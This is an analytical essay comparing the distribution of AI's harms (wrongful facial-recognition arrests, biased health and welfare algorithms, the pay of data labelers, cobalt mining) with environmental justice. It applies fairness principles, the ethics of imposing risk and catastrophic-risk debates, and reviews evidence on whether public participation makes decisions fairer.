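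In the United States, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, says he lost his job, his home and custody of two children after one such arrest (Oladeji, 2026, *North Carolina man says AI misidentification led to wrongful arrest*). *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that police in 32% of US jurisdictions used face recognition in 2025, up from 24% in 2022, but the available data can't show whether harm has grown faster or slower than use.

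Correction can also take years. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next year after he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective go ahead and ruled that an uncorroborated AI match cannot justify an arrest, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

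Policing software does not always burden Black neighborhoods more heavily. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated three programs that tell police where to patrol in Baltimore. With all crime records as input, eight of the ten neighborhoods that one program, PredPol, most often over-policed were white. The other two programs did not show this pattern.

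### Health care and welfare

An error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted patients' costs about as well for Black patients as for white patients. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients got lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

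*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes how the Dutch tax authority used a program that scored childcare benefit claims for the risk of fraud or error and treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, often demanded that they repay everything they had received, and took years to admit the mistake. Low-income families claimed the most and could least afford to repay, so they were both more exposed to these errors and more harmed by them. The program was only partly to blame, because wrongful accusations had begun before officials introduced it and the repayment rules were harsh.

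### Data workers and miners

Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that workers who labeled descriptions of violence and abuse for Sama, an OpenAI contractor, took home $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered its other costs. Workers told Perrigo that the material had scarred them mentally.

The best-known medical evidence comes from content moderation, a job similar to labeling data for AI. In late 2024, *The Guardian* reported that a Kenyan psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated content for Facebook. They were suing the company and the contractor, so they may have been worse affected than other moderators. The diagnoses show that moderation can do serious harm, but not how common such harm is among data labelers.

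Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, argue that low- and middle-income countries supply much of the labor and many of the minerals for AI but may miss out on its benefits. They ask whether people can reach a minimum level of things such as health, safety and control over their surroundings. By that standard, one can object to a wage or working condition even when it is better than the local alternatives. They also cite an estimate that rich countries drained $242 trillion from poorer ones between 1990 and 2015 through unequal trade in resources and labor. That figure covers the whole economy and doesn't isolate AI's share.

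Mining is closer to the pollution cases because it harms people who live near the mine. Banza Lubaba Nkulu and colleagues (2018) studied a neighborhood in Kolwezi, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where residents had begun digging for cobalt among the houses. People there had much more cobalt in their blood and urine than people in a nearby area, and the difference was greatest in children. Most cobalt goes into batteries for cars and consumer electronics, so AI hardware accounts for only a small part of this harm. Sahebi and Formosa acknowledge that their concerns about mining apply to other industries too.

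### Which causes carry over from pollution

One explanation for where companies put hazardous waste is that they choose places with weak political resistance. Weak resistance also affects decisions about AI. British police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their face search was biased, and they raised the match threshold, which removed much of the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

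Police forces had a channel for complaints, but the people at risk of a wrong match, unlike people who can see the trucks at a nearby landfill, did not know that anyone was making a decision. The UK's data regulator said it had not been told about the bias either, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. Police had a reason for the change, since some of the lost leads would have identified criminals, but they weighed that benefit without hearing from the people who would bear the risk.

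Unequal enforcement also carries over to AI. According to Osorio's complaint, Florence's police policy already treated a face match as only a lead, but he was arrested anyway. The British government has bought a replacement for its face search, and the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says the new software has settings at which it is accurate and performs about equally well for all groups. Police will still be able to change the settings, so the benefit depends on whether anyone checks which ones they use.

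The American health program also closely matches the "side-effect" discrimination that Mohai and Saha described. It did not have to use race to disadvantage Black patients, because past spending already reflected unequal care.

Land prices do not explain biased software, since a hiring program costs about the same to run whichever applicants it rejects. But low wages play a similar role in data work, because a company can send labeling to wherever labor is cheapest. Workers with few other job options have little power to demand counseling or higher pay.

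Moving into a polluted neighborhood has no real counterpart with AI, since nobody acquires a dialect or skin color because an employer or police force bought a program. People can sometimes escape a bad system by paying for a better chatbot or writing in standard English, but the first takes money and the second requires them to hide how they normally speak. Neither option helps someone whose photo is already in a police database.

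## What would count as a fair distribution of AI's risks?

People who agree on who bears AI's burdens can still disagree about whether the distribution is fair, because they judge fairness by different principles. Philosophers and pollution researchers use at least five such principles. Many of AI's burdens are also risks rather than certain harms, which raises the question of when one person may expose another to danger at all.

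### Five principles

Utilitarians add up everyone's losses, usually multiplying each by its probability if the outcome is uncertain, and choose the option with the smallest total, no matter who bears the losses. Han and colleagues did something close to this when they simulated moving computing to places where its electricity would do less damage to health.

According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette presumes in her 2002 book *Environmental Justice* that equal treatment is defensible and that only unequal treatment needs a justification. An unequal split can sometimes be justified, but whoever wants it has to make the case.

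John Rawls gave priority to the worst off. He imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing what position they would have in it, and thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, the economist John Harsanyi had already used a similar thought experiment and reached the utilitarian answer. Harsanyi let the choosers know how many people would hold each position. If a fifth of the population were migrant workers, each chooser would assume a 20% chance of being one and pick the rules with the best average result. Prioritarians take a position in between, giving extra weight to harm suffered by badly off people but still counting everyone else's.

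A safety threshold caps the risk any one person may bear, however much good the activity does. Federal air pollution limits work roughly this way.

The remaining principle is that whoever benefits from an activity should bear its burdens. Shrader-Frechette (2007), in *Human Rights and Duties to Alleviate Environmental Injustice*, argues that citizens who benefit from institutions that help cause serious environmental injustice must either stop taking part in them or help reform them. By this standard, it is unfair that Black Americans are exposed to more fine-particle pollution than their own spending causes.

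### One decision, five verdicts

Suppose a company wants to build power plants for a data center near two neighborhoods of equal size, Millside and Hilltop. Pollution already makes 100 people a year ill in Millside and 20 in Hilltop. Option A is one efficient plant that would cause 90 new cases a year in the neighborhood beside it and 10 in the other. Option B is two smaller, dirtier plants that would cause 60 new cases a year in each neighborhood.

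| | New cases, Millside | New cases, Hilltop | New cases, total | All cases, Millside | All cases, Hilltop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, plant in Millside | 90 | 10 | 100 | 190 | 30 |
| Option A, plant in Hilltop | 10 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Option B | 60 | 60 | 120 | 160 | 80 |

We first assume that Option A's plant can only go in Millside. A utilitarian chooses Option A because it makes 20 fewer people ill. Someone who wants equal shares chooses Option B. Someone who gives priority to the worst off also chooses Option B, because under it no neighborhood gets more than 60 new cases.

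Under a threshold, the permitted options depend on where the regulator sets the limit. A limit of 70 new cases per neighborhood allows only Option B, a limit of 100 allows both, and a limit of 50 allows neither. Matching burdens to benefits also requires knowing who gains from the data center. If Hilltop gets 80% of the jobs and tax revenue, Option B comes closer to a fair match, because Hilltop would have half of the new cases instead of a tenth. If Millside got 90% of the gains, Option A would match them exactly.

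If the company could build Option A's plant in Hilltop, people who look only at new cases would still disagree, since Option B remains the equal split. But if they count existing pollution, all five principles can support the Hilltop plant, so in this example whether to count it matters more than which principle to hold. The Hilltop plant ties for the lowest total, leaves both neighborhoods with 110 cases, and gives the worse-off neighborhood the best result available. It is also the only option that would keep each neighborhood within a limit of 150 cases, existing and new combined, and it puts most of the new burden where most of the benefits go.

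### Cumulative burden

A group's cumulative burden is what it already bears plus what a new decision adds. Option B adds the same burden to both neighborhoods but leaves Millside with twice as many cases as Hilltop.

Chambliss and colleagues find the same problem in policies that reduce pollution. One goal they describe is "equal improvement", or cutting every group's exposure by the same amount. If a cleanup prevented 20 cases a year in each neighborhood, Millside would still have 80 more than Hilltop. They contrast this with equalizing exposure, helping the most exposed people first, and giving extra weight to groups whose health has already been damaged by discrimination.

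Even a utilitarian should accept the health argument for this extra weight. Suppose Millside residents are already in poor health, so the same dose of pollution makes them ill at twice the rate used in the table. A plant in Millside would then cause 190 new cases in total and Option B would cause 180, so Option B would also do less total harm. This holds whenever Millside's true rate is more than about 1.67 times the one in the table.

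Regulators can miss a cumulative burden when they judge projects one at a time. Mississippi regulators, for example, reviewed xAI's permanent plant without including the temporary turbines already running in Southaven.

Hilltop residents could object that they did not cause Millside's pollution and should not have to make up for it. That objection is weaker if they have used electricity from Millside's older plants. But if those plants served a distant city, the city has more of a duty to Millside than Hilltop does.

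Cumulative burden is harder to measure for AI in general than for air pollution, because nobody has a good common unit for harms as different as asthma and wrongful arrest. Economists can put a dollar value on each, but the total would depend heavily on the values they chose. A rougher method is to rank groups separately on each kind of burden and look for those that are among the worst off on several.

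### Equal shares and total harm

A more equal distribution can harm more people. Option B makes 20 more people ill than Option A, and a plan that caused 90 cases in each neighborhood would be more equal than one that caused 90 in one and 10 in the other. Philosophers call this problem leveling down. Chambliss and colleagues say that raising the exposure of the least exposed group is neither relevant in practice nor desirable. Shrader-Frechette's presumption also allows an unequal split here, since avoiding 80 illnesses that benefit no one is a good reason for it. Someone who gives priority to the worst off doesn't face the problem, because making Hilltop sicker doesn't help Millside.

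Option B is harder to judge because it does benefit Millside. Compared with a plant in Millside, it prevents 30 cases there but adds 50 in Hilltop. A prioritarian should prefer it only if preventing a case in Millside matters more than 1.67 times as much as preventing one in Hilltop. People will disagree about that weight, but stating it makes clear what they disagree about.

Others object that total harm matters more than its spread. Nearly all the projected increase in data centers' emissions comes from growth rather than location, so reducing the total can easily help more people than moving it. In the example, a filter that halved the Millside plant's pollution would leave 45 new cases there and 5 in Hilltop, which is better for both neighborhoods than Option B. Adding the filters that most of xAI's turbines lack would be a reduction of this kind. But once the cheap reductions have been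 made, somebody still has to decide where the remaining pollution goes, and considering only the total gives them no reason to avoid always sending it to Millside.

### When is it acceptable to put someone at risk?

Minimizing expected harm can also conflict with fairness. In one of the Stanford entry's examples, a decision-maker must expose either one person to a 90% chance of death or 100 people to a 1% chance each. The first choice leads to 0.9 expected deaths and the second to 1, so exposing the one person minimizes expected deaths, but many people would rather spread the risk.

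Probabilities also leave out how a risk comes about. Throwing a brick at someone from a tall building is worse than dropping it without checking who is below, and it matters whether the people below agreed to stand there. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, points out that people mostly choose individual risks, such as a fatty diet, but that societal risks, such as those from a liquefied gas facility, tend to be imposed on them.

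Requiring everyone's consent would avoid imposing risks, but it would let any resident of a town stop others from driving there. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm has to be before it no longer violates a person's rights. Any cutoff looks arbitrary, because people who believe in such rights usually think stealing even a penny violates them. Steigleder concludes in *Risk and Rights* that we have to qualify the right not to be put at risk, but can't treat such risks as unobjectionable.

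The philosopher of risk Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right may be overridden if the risk is part of a fair system of exchange that works to that person's advantage. I may endanger you by driving because you may endanger me in the same way, and we both get to travel. The exchange can also involve different kinds of risks and benefits, so a patient might accept the chance of an AI system's error in return for a better diagnosis. Facial recognition searches by police are harder to justify this way, because everyone shares any added safety, while the people whose photos are in the database bear the risk of a wrong match.

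### Before or after someone gets hurt

Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, a rule is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it. Scanlon compares individuals' objections one at a time and does not add them up, so ten million people's slight discomfort can't outweigh one person's death. Contractualists disagree about how to apply this test to risk.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) uses the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Each of ten million people like him has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of serious injury from falling airplane parts. On the ex ante view, which judges the risk beforehand, each person's objection is tiny and flying is acceptable. On the ex post view, which considers the expected result, about ten people will be badly hurt, and their objections count in full even though nobody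 yet knows who they are. Without compensation, those objections would outweigh any passenger's interest in flying. That seems too strict, because it would rule out many ordinary activities.

Endörfer argues that compensation solves this problem for the ex post view but exposes a flaw in the ex ante one. If $500,000 would fully make up for an injury like Jeb's, the airlines could pay that to each injured person or pay all ten million people 50 cents in advance. Both plans would cost about $5 million and have the same expected value for each person at risk. On the ex ante view, nobody has grounds to reject the 50 cents, so Jeb is owed nothing more when he loses an arm, a result Endörfer calls callous.

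A defender of the ex ante view can reply that we have a separate duty to help injured people. If that duty covers only a ride to the hospital, Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be. If it requires help worth $500,000, flying becomes acceptable on the ex post view too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage. Endörfer's argument seems persuasive when payment is possible. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harm that happens and the risk people have to live with.

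The disagreement matters for AI systems that are used on many people and rarely make mistakes. A police force that runs thousands of face searches can expect to implicate an innocent person, but it can't know in advance who that will be. On Endörfer's view, the force should guarantee compensation before it starts searching. Alain Vizcay Osorio, the man arrested in Kentucky after a false match, had to sue for compensation.

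*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) argues that putting people at risk can wrong them even if nobody gets hurt. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, attacked Google's self-driving cars during trials in the city. One couple, whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit, complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part in a "beta test". Companies had moved trials to Arizona partly to avoid stricter safety rules elsewhere, and nothing required them or the state to consult residents.

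Maheshwari and Nyholm describe this wrong as domination. It involves one party having power over people who depend on that party and lack control over how it uses the power. An enslaved person with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind. Similarly, a careful company can dominate the people it puts at risk if only its goodwill keeps them safe. Equal exposure does not excuse domination either, since two drunk drivers on the same road each have power over the other's life.

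### Catastrophic AI risk

If fairness required only equal exposure to risk, nobody could complain about their share of the risk of an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, rich and poor alike. But control over that risk and the profits from creating it are very unequal. The 272 experts consulted for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI's risks, and assigned the most responsibility for addressing those risks to developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it.

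The experts thought that, if current practices continue, 18 of the 24 risks they considered each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. They counted a million deaths or a $100 billion loss as catastrophic, so these are not estimates of the chance of extinction. Smaller catastrophes, such as an engineered epidemic, would also harm people less equally than extinction would.

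Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, treats the gamble of releasing advanced AI as a wrong done to everyone exposed to it. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked few or none of the world's eight billion people about releasing GPT-5. The model has since come out without causing such a disaster, but that doesn't answer Häggström's objection, because taking a risk can be wrong even if no harm follows.

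Häggström accepts that some chance of catastrophe is too small to worry about, but he disagrees with where others have set the limit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance that continued AI development causes human extinction, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, though he doubts that multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses is a reliable guide.

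He also rejects individual consent as the test, since a single refusal would stop any project that affects everyone. He asks instead for democratic consent from a well-informed public. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a legal argument for a similar kind of public control. It starts from the human right to life and argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal disease rather than to reckless gambling. Disease, aging and other misfortunes kill 170,000 people a day, and a successful superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. On this view, deciding not to build it also exposes people to danger.

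Bostrom's simplest calculation counts only people alive now. Suppose they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. When he then allows for safety research, the best choice in many of his models is to wait, usually for less than ten years. He says that the results do not by themselves imply any particular policy.

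Bostrom also argues that giving priority to the worst off favors moving faster. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a catastrophe and may not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer launch. The argument depends on what makes someone badly off. If 70 years counts as a full life, young people have the most to lose, and the best launch date is later. Bostrom rejects that view because extra years in good health would still be valuable to a 70-year-old.

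His argument leaves out who would profit and, more seriously for the poor, who would get the treatments. By the same formula, if success meant 60 years of life instead of 1,400, someone certain to be treated could accept a risk of up to 33%, while someone with a one-in-ten chance of treatment could accept only about 5%. With the 1,400-year figure, even a one-in-a-hundred chance would justify a risk of about 25%, so the argument for speed relies heavily on enormous gains in lifespan.

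Häggström replies in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* never mentions consent, ignores what people want, and leaves out future generations. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The defense in the paper's online discussion is that its focus on people alive today is one part of a fuller moral view.

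The surgery comparison also works against Bostrom, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission and this operation would involve eight billion patients at once, many of them healthy. But a pause also raises the problem of consent, since a dying person who wants to take the gamble would have to accept other people's decision to wait. A legitimate public decision could answer both objections better than a company acting alone. The people making the choice may also hold unusual values. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, claims that many AI company employees lean toward utilitarianism and are far from representative of the public.

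Endörfer's solution of paying victims afterward doesn't work for extinction. The ex post view gives Jeb's injury full weight because someone is almost certain to be hurt, but it may not do the same for extinction. If AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone, there is a 98% chance that it kills nobody, and Endörfer allows that the ex post view might discount a harm that unlikely. Even so, a 2% risk of death is 20,000 times Jeb's risk of injury, so everyone has a strong objection on the ex ante view.

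Domination seems the best account of what is wrong when people face equal risk but have unequal control over it. This account doesn't depend on a precise probability of disaster, and it explains why a careful developer would still need outside checks. A regulator with the power to stop a release would reduce this wrong even if it rarely used that power. But the account doesn't settle how much risk to allow, so the regulator still needs a threshold or some other principle.

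### Do present harms and catastrophic risks compete?

Jecker and colleagues (2024) argue that headlines about existential risk distract from immediate threats and from sharing AI's risks and benefits fairly. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organization, takes long-term risks seriously but wants a different emphasis. Writing for the organization, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that extreme positions about superintelligence weaken AI governance.

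One reply is that the two kinds of harm are connected. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that smaller harms could build up into a catastrophe without any single decisive event. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also put environmental harm and inequality among the five risks most likely to become catastrophic even with practical safeguards. The other three were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power. But money spent on one of these problems can't be spent on another.

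Contractualists might settle some of that competition by comparing individuals' claims. *If Contractualism, Then AMF* argues that Scanlon's theory favors paying for antimalarial bednets, because a child at high risk of malaria has a stronger claim to help than someone whose already tiny risk of dying in a catastrophe would fall slightly. But if the risk from AI is several percent, reducing it substantially could matter as much to each person as many ordinary health measures do.

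The risk of AI-assisted weapons and the pollution from AI facilities probably compete most for news coverage and lawmakers' time. They compete less for experts, since a biologist who tests whether a model can help design a weapon would not otherwise be measuring nitrogen dioxide in Southaven.

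## Has public participation made environmental decisions fairer?

Public participation has often left Americans more satisfied with environmental decisions, and it has sometimes improved the decisions. There is much less evidence that it has changed who lives with the pollution. Most US laws on public participation give residents information and a hearing but let officials approve a project over their objections. The federal government withdrew several of its environmental justice policies in 2025, so some of the strongest remaining protections are in state law.

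### Arnstein's ladder

In the 1960s Sherry Arnstein advised the US housing department on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal program to rebuild poor urban neighborhoods. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) draws on such programs to rank eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result.

| Rung | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Residents run the program |
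| 7. Delegated power | Residents hold most of the seats, or a veto |
| 6. Partnership | Residents and officials negotiate and share decisions |
| 5. Placation | A few residents get seats but not enough votes to win |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions and may ignore them |
| 3. Informing | Officials tell residents what they plan |
| 2. Therapy | Officials try to "cure" residents instead of fixing the problem |
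| 1. Manipulation | Officials use residents' names to endorse a plan |

Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation classes the bottom two rungs as nonparticipation, the middle three as tokenism, and the top three as citizen power. In disputes over pollution or AI, the main question is whether a community is informed, is consulted, shares power or can refuse. The ladder has no separate rung for refusal, which corresponds to the veto that Arnstein included under delegated power.

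One of her examples shows how little a meeting can achieve. Officials in Providence, Rhode Island, planned six small playgrounds for a neighborhood that was half Black and half white, with four in the white part. When Black representatives objected, an official gave a long technical answer about land costs that most residents did not understand, and they endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see that the budget allowed a fairer split.

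The ladder ranks power, but more power for one community does not always make the overall result fairer. Chatham County residents used their influence to keep North Carolina's contaminated soil out of their landfill, and the soil went to Warren County instead.

### Federal rights to be informed and consulted

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires a federal agency to publish an environmental impact statement before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment. In Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council (1989), the Supreme Court held that the act prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. An agency can therefore predict serious harm to a neighborhood and still approve the project, as long as it studied the harm properly. Opponents who win in court usually get only a better study, although the delay can give them some bargaining power.

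In 2025 the White House withdrew the common rules that told agencies how to prepare environmental impact statements, and agencies rewrote their own procedures. That year the Supreme Court also told judges, in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, to defer more to agencies about what a statement has to cover. The National Environmental Policy Act remained in force, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed a permitting bill that New Jersey LCV (2026), a conservation group, said would weaken environmental justice protections. The group supports removing obstacles to clean energy projects, so its objection was not to faster permits in general.

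Separate federal and state pollution laws govern permit hearings, and the 2025 repeals left most of them in place. A regulator typically publishes a draft permit, takes comments and holds a hearing if enough people ask for one. It has to answer significant objections, but public opposition alone is not a reason to refuse a permit if the facility meets the legal standards. Southaven residents got only this kind of consultation when they opposed xAI's permanent power plant.

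President Clinton's 1994 order told federal agencies to identify and address disproportionately high and adverse effects of their programs on minority and low-income communities. But it expressly created no right that anyone could enforce in court, and any later president could cancel it. President Trump canceled it on January 21, 2025, and the EPA then moved to close its environmental justice offices.

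### Civil rights complaints after Sandoval

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars recipients of federal money, including state environmental regulators, from racial discrimination. Federal agencies also adopted rules against policies with a discriminatory effect, whatever their intent. These rules suited pollution cases, where intent is hard to prove.

In April 2001, a federal judge relied on civil rights rules against discriminatory effects to block a cement plant's permits in Camden, New Jersey, because the state had not considered the plant's effect on a mostly minority neighborhood that already had many polluters. Five days later, the Supreme Court held in Alexander v. Sandoval, a case about English-only driving tests in Alabama, that private individuals cannot sue to enforce such rules. An appeals court reversed the Camden ruling that December.

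Residents could still sue over intentional discrimination or complain to the agency that funded the regulator. The complaint process was very slow. Deloitte, a consulting firm, evaluated the EPA's civil rights office in 2011 and found that the office had accepted or dismissed only 6% of 247 complaints within its 20-day deadline. The EPA took until January 2017 to reach a finding on a 1992 complaint about a power plant near Flint, Michigan. It found that state officials had discriminated against Black residents in the permit hearings, but by then the plant had been running for more than 20 years.

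In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to make enforcing the rules on discriminatory effects a low priority, and in December the Justice Department removed those rules from its own regulations. The ban on intentional discrimination remains, but for most communities near a polluter it is the hardest part of the law to use.

### New Jersey's duty to refuse

A 2020 New Jersey law requires regulators to reject some facilities because of the pollution a neighborhood already has. *In the Matter of the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (2026), a state appeals court ruling, describes how the law works. It covers small census areas where at least 35% of households have low incomes, at least 40% of residents belong to a minority, or at least 40% of households have limited English. A company seeking a permit for certain types of polluting facility there must assess both the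 existing burdens and those from its facility, publish the results and hold a hearing in the community. The state must then wait at least 45 days before deciding.

If a new facility would add to a cumulative burden that is already higher than elsewhere, the state must deny the permit unless the facility serves a compelling public interest in that community. Companies can't meet this test by promising jobs or local business. Mondaq's *New Jersey EJ Rules Withstand Judicial Review* reports that the court upheld this exclusion. But the state can only impose conditions on expansions and renewals. The law doesn't list data centers, but it would cover one whose generators could emit 100 tons of an air pollutant a year, because that data center would count as a major source.

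Residents still don't have a veto, so on Arnstein's ladder they are only consulted. But they gain a regulator with a legal duty that they can ask a court to enforce. That duty applies however many people come to the hearing, which matters for neighborhoods that find it hard to organize.

The first major decision under the law disappointed the people who had fought for the law. In July 2024 the state allowed a backup gas power plant at a sewage works in Newark's Ironbound, a neighborhood that already had three power plants and the state's largest trash incinerator. The sewage works had lost power during Superstorm Sandy in 2012 and released 840 million gallons of raw sewage. Parry reports in *New Jersey to allow power plant hotly fought by Newark residents* that the state required solar panels and battery storage so that the facility's total pollution would fall.

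If that works, approval could leave the neighborhood better off than refusal. Opponents say renewable power could have met the need without a gas plant. Earthjustice's *Defying Logic, New Jersey Green Lights Yet Another Gas Power Plant* reports that the commission that runs the sewage works later voted to build the plant after nearly five hours of opposing comments. Earthjustice represents a community group challenging the plant. Inside Climate News' *The Fight Over New Jersey’s Tough Environmental Justice Law* reports that by March 2026 two judges had halted construction while the cases continued.

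Industry groups are also challenging the state's rules for applying the law. The rules stay in force while the New Jersey Supreme Court reviews four parts of them (Antzoulis, 2026, *New Jersey Supreme Court to Review NJDEP's Environmental Justice Rules*). One part extends the law to facilities in census areas that have no residents but border an overburdened community. Without it, a company could avoid the law by building in an industrial zone next to the community. The same boundary problem distorted early studies of hazardous waste. Another part requires major new or expanded polluters to use the most effective feasible pollution controls, regardless of cost.

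California, Connecticut, Minnesota and Massachusetts have laws on similar issues, and some people expect the one New York passed in 2023 to be even stricter.

### Satisfaction is the easiest outcome to find

Participation can make people more satisfied with a process, improve the decision, or distribute burdens more fairly. Researchers have measured satisfaction most often, usually by asking participants.

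An experiment by Joseph Arvai, described in the National Academies' *The Effects of Public Participation*, shows why satisfaction proves little about the other two. Arvai gave 378 people the same information about NASA's plan to use a nuclear generator in space. He told some that experts alone had made the decision, and others that the public had taken part. The second group supported the same decision more, although both groups ranked the risks similarly and nobody in either group had taken part in the decision. An agency could therefore gain support by advertising a consultation that changed nothing.

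The same chapter, from a 2008 National Research Council assessment, describes a comparison of eight EPA rules that the agency negotiated with interested groups and six that it wrote in the usual way. The 152 participants surveyed rated the negotiated rules better on 13 of 15 measures, including the quality of the scientific analysis. But the negotiated rules led to lawsuits just as often. In another comparison, people involved in managing 20 estuaries under a participatory federal program reported more trust and fairness than people at 10 other estuaries, but did worse on a measure of actual cooperation. The estuaries in the program may have had harder problems to begin with.

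### Better decisions, as participants judge them

In *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation*, Beierle and Cayford (2001) assembled the largest body of evidence on whether participation works. They screened more than 1,800 published case studies and chose 239 from the United States, covering processes from public hearings to formal mediation. Researchers scored each case on more than 100 features, including how well it met five goals.

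| Goal | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educating participants | 77% | 15% | 9% |
| Improving the decision | 68% | 14% | 18% |
| Resolving conflict | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Including public values in the decision | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| Building trust in institutions | 45% | 14% | 41% |

The percentages cover only the cases with enough information on each goal, which ranged from 86 cases for trust to 195 for public values. Successful cases were somewhat more likely to be in the sample, but Beierle and Cayford found that this did not change their main conclusions.

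Participation can improve a decision by bringing in local knowledge. Neighborhood stores in Denver overcharged poor residents, and planners assumed the residents needed lessons in how to shop. Residents explained that the stores also gave credit and cashed welfare checks, which nobody else nearby would do. Arnstein writes that the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead of offering the lessons.

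In a later analysis of the same 239 cases, more than 90% of negotiations and mediations were highly successful, compared with fewer than a quarter of the cases based on public meetings and hearings. Part of that success came from leaving out people or issues. In 36% of the 73 consensus-seeking cases that resolved a conflict, the group had excluded someone, lost its dissenters or avoided an issue.

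State officials picked 11 people to discuss how to control a deer herd near Rochester, New York, and the group reached a consensus with little outside input. Opponents then got a court order that delayed the plan, and someone left fake pipe bombs at two households that supported it.

The National Research Council concluded that participation improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions on average, but that a bad participatory process can produce worse results than a less participatory one. It also found little sign that officials must choose between quality and legitimacy, since results on the five goals tended to rise and fall together. That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks because much of the research relies on participants' own ratings, and people who enjoyed a process may rate everything about it highly.

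### Who comes to the hearing

Participants resembled the wider public in income, education and similar characteristics in only about a quarter of Beierle and Cayford's cases with relevant data. Speakers at local hearings are also unrepresentative, even though anyone can attend. In *Who Participates in Local Government?*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019) used meeting minutes from 97 cities and towns around Boston to identify people who spoke about new housing, and matched them with voter records. The speakers were more likely than other voters to be older, male, longtime residents and homeowners. About 63% opposed the proposed housing, and about 15% supported it.

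Housing differs from pollution because a new apartment building helps people who need homes, while an incinerator rarely does much for its neighbors. But the reasons for the imbalance in who attends probably apply to both. A homeowner has an investment to protect and may have a free evening, while a tenant who works nights has neither. The apartments' future residents can't attend as neighbors, and neither can people in other states who breathe a power plant's exhaust.

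### Does participation change who bears the burden?

None of Beierle and Cayford's five goals for public participation concerns how pollution is distributed, so a process could score high on all five and still lead to an incinerator being built in the poorest neighborhood.

Giving everyone the same right to object can make the distribution of harms less fair. Suppose a waste company can build in either of two towns at the same cost. Residents of the richer town have a 50% chance of delaying the project through hearings and lawsuits, while residents of the poorer town have a 10% chance. If a delay costs $4 million, the expected cost of delay is $2 million in the richer town and $400,000 in the poorer one. The company had no reason to prefer either town before residents could object, but now it will choose the poorer one. Hamilton found that hazardous waste companies planned expansions where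 they expected less organized resistance, which fits this pattern.

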